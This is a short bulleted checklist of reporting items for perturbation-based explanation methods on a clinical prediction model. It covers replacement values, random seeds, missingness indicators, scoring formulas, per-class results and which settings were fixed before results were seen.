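- the replacement value on the model's scale, the data it came from, and how many later cells received it
- the number of draws and the random seed, if the replacement was random
- whether the edit also updated missingness indicators and elapsed times
- how many cells actually changed value
- the baseline or replacement value inside each explanation method
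- the formula for the score, the model output it used and the hour of the prediction
- the results for each class and for the controls
- whether the margins of error reflect different patients, data splits or trained models
- which of these settings the researchers fixed before they saw any results.
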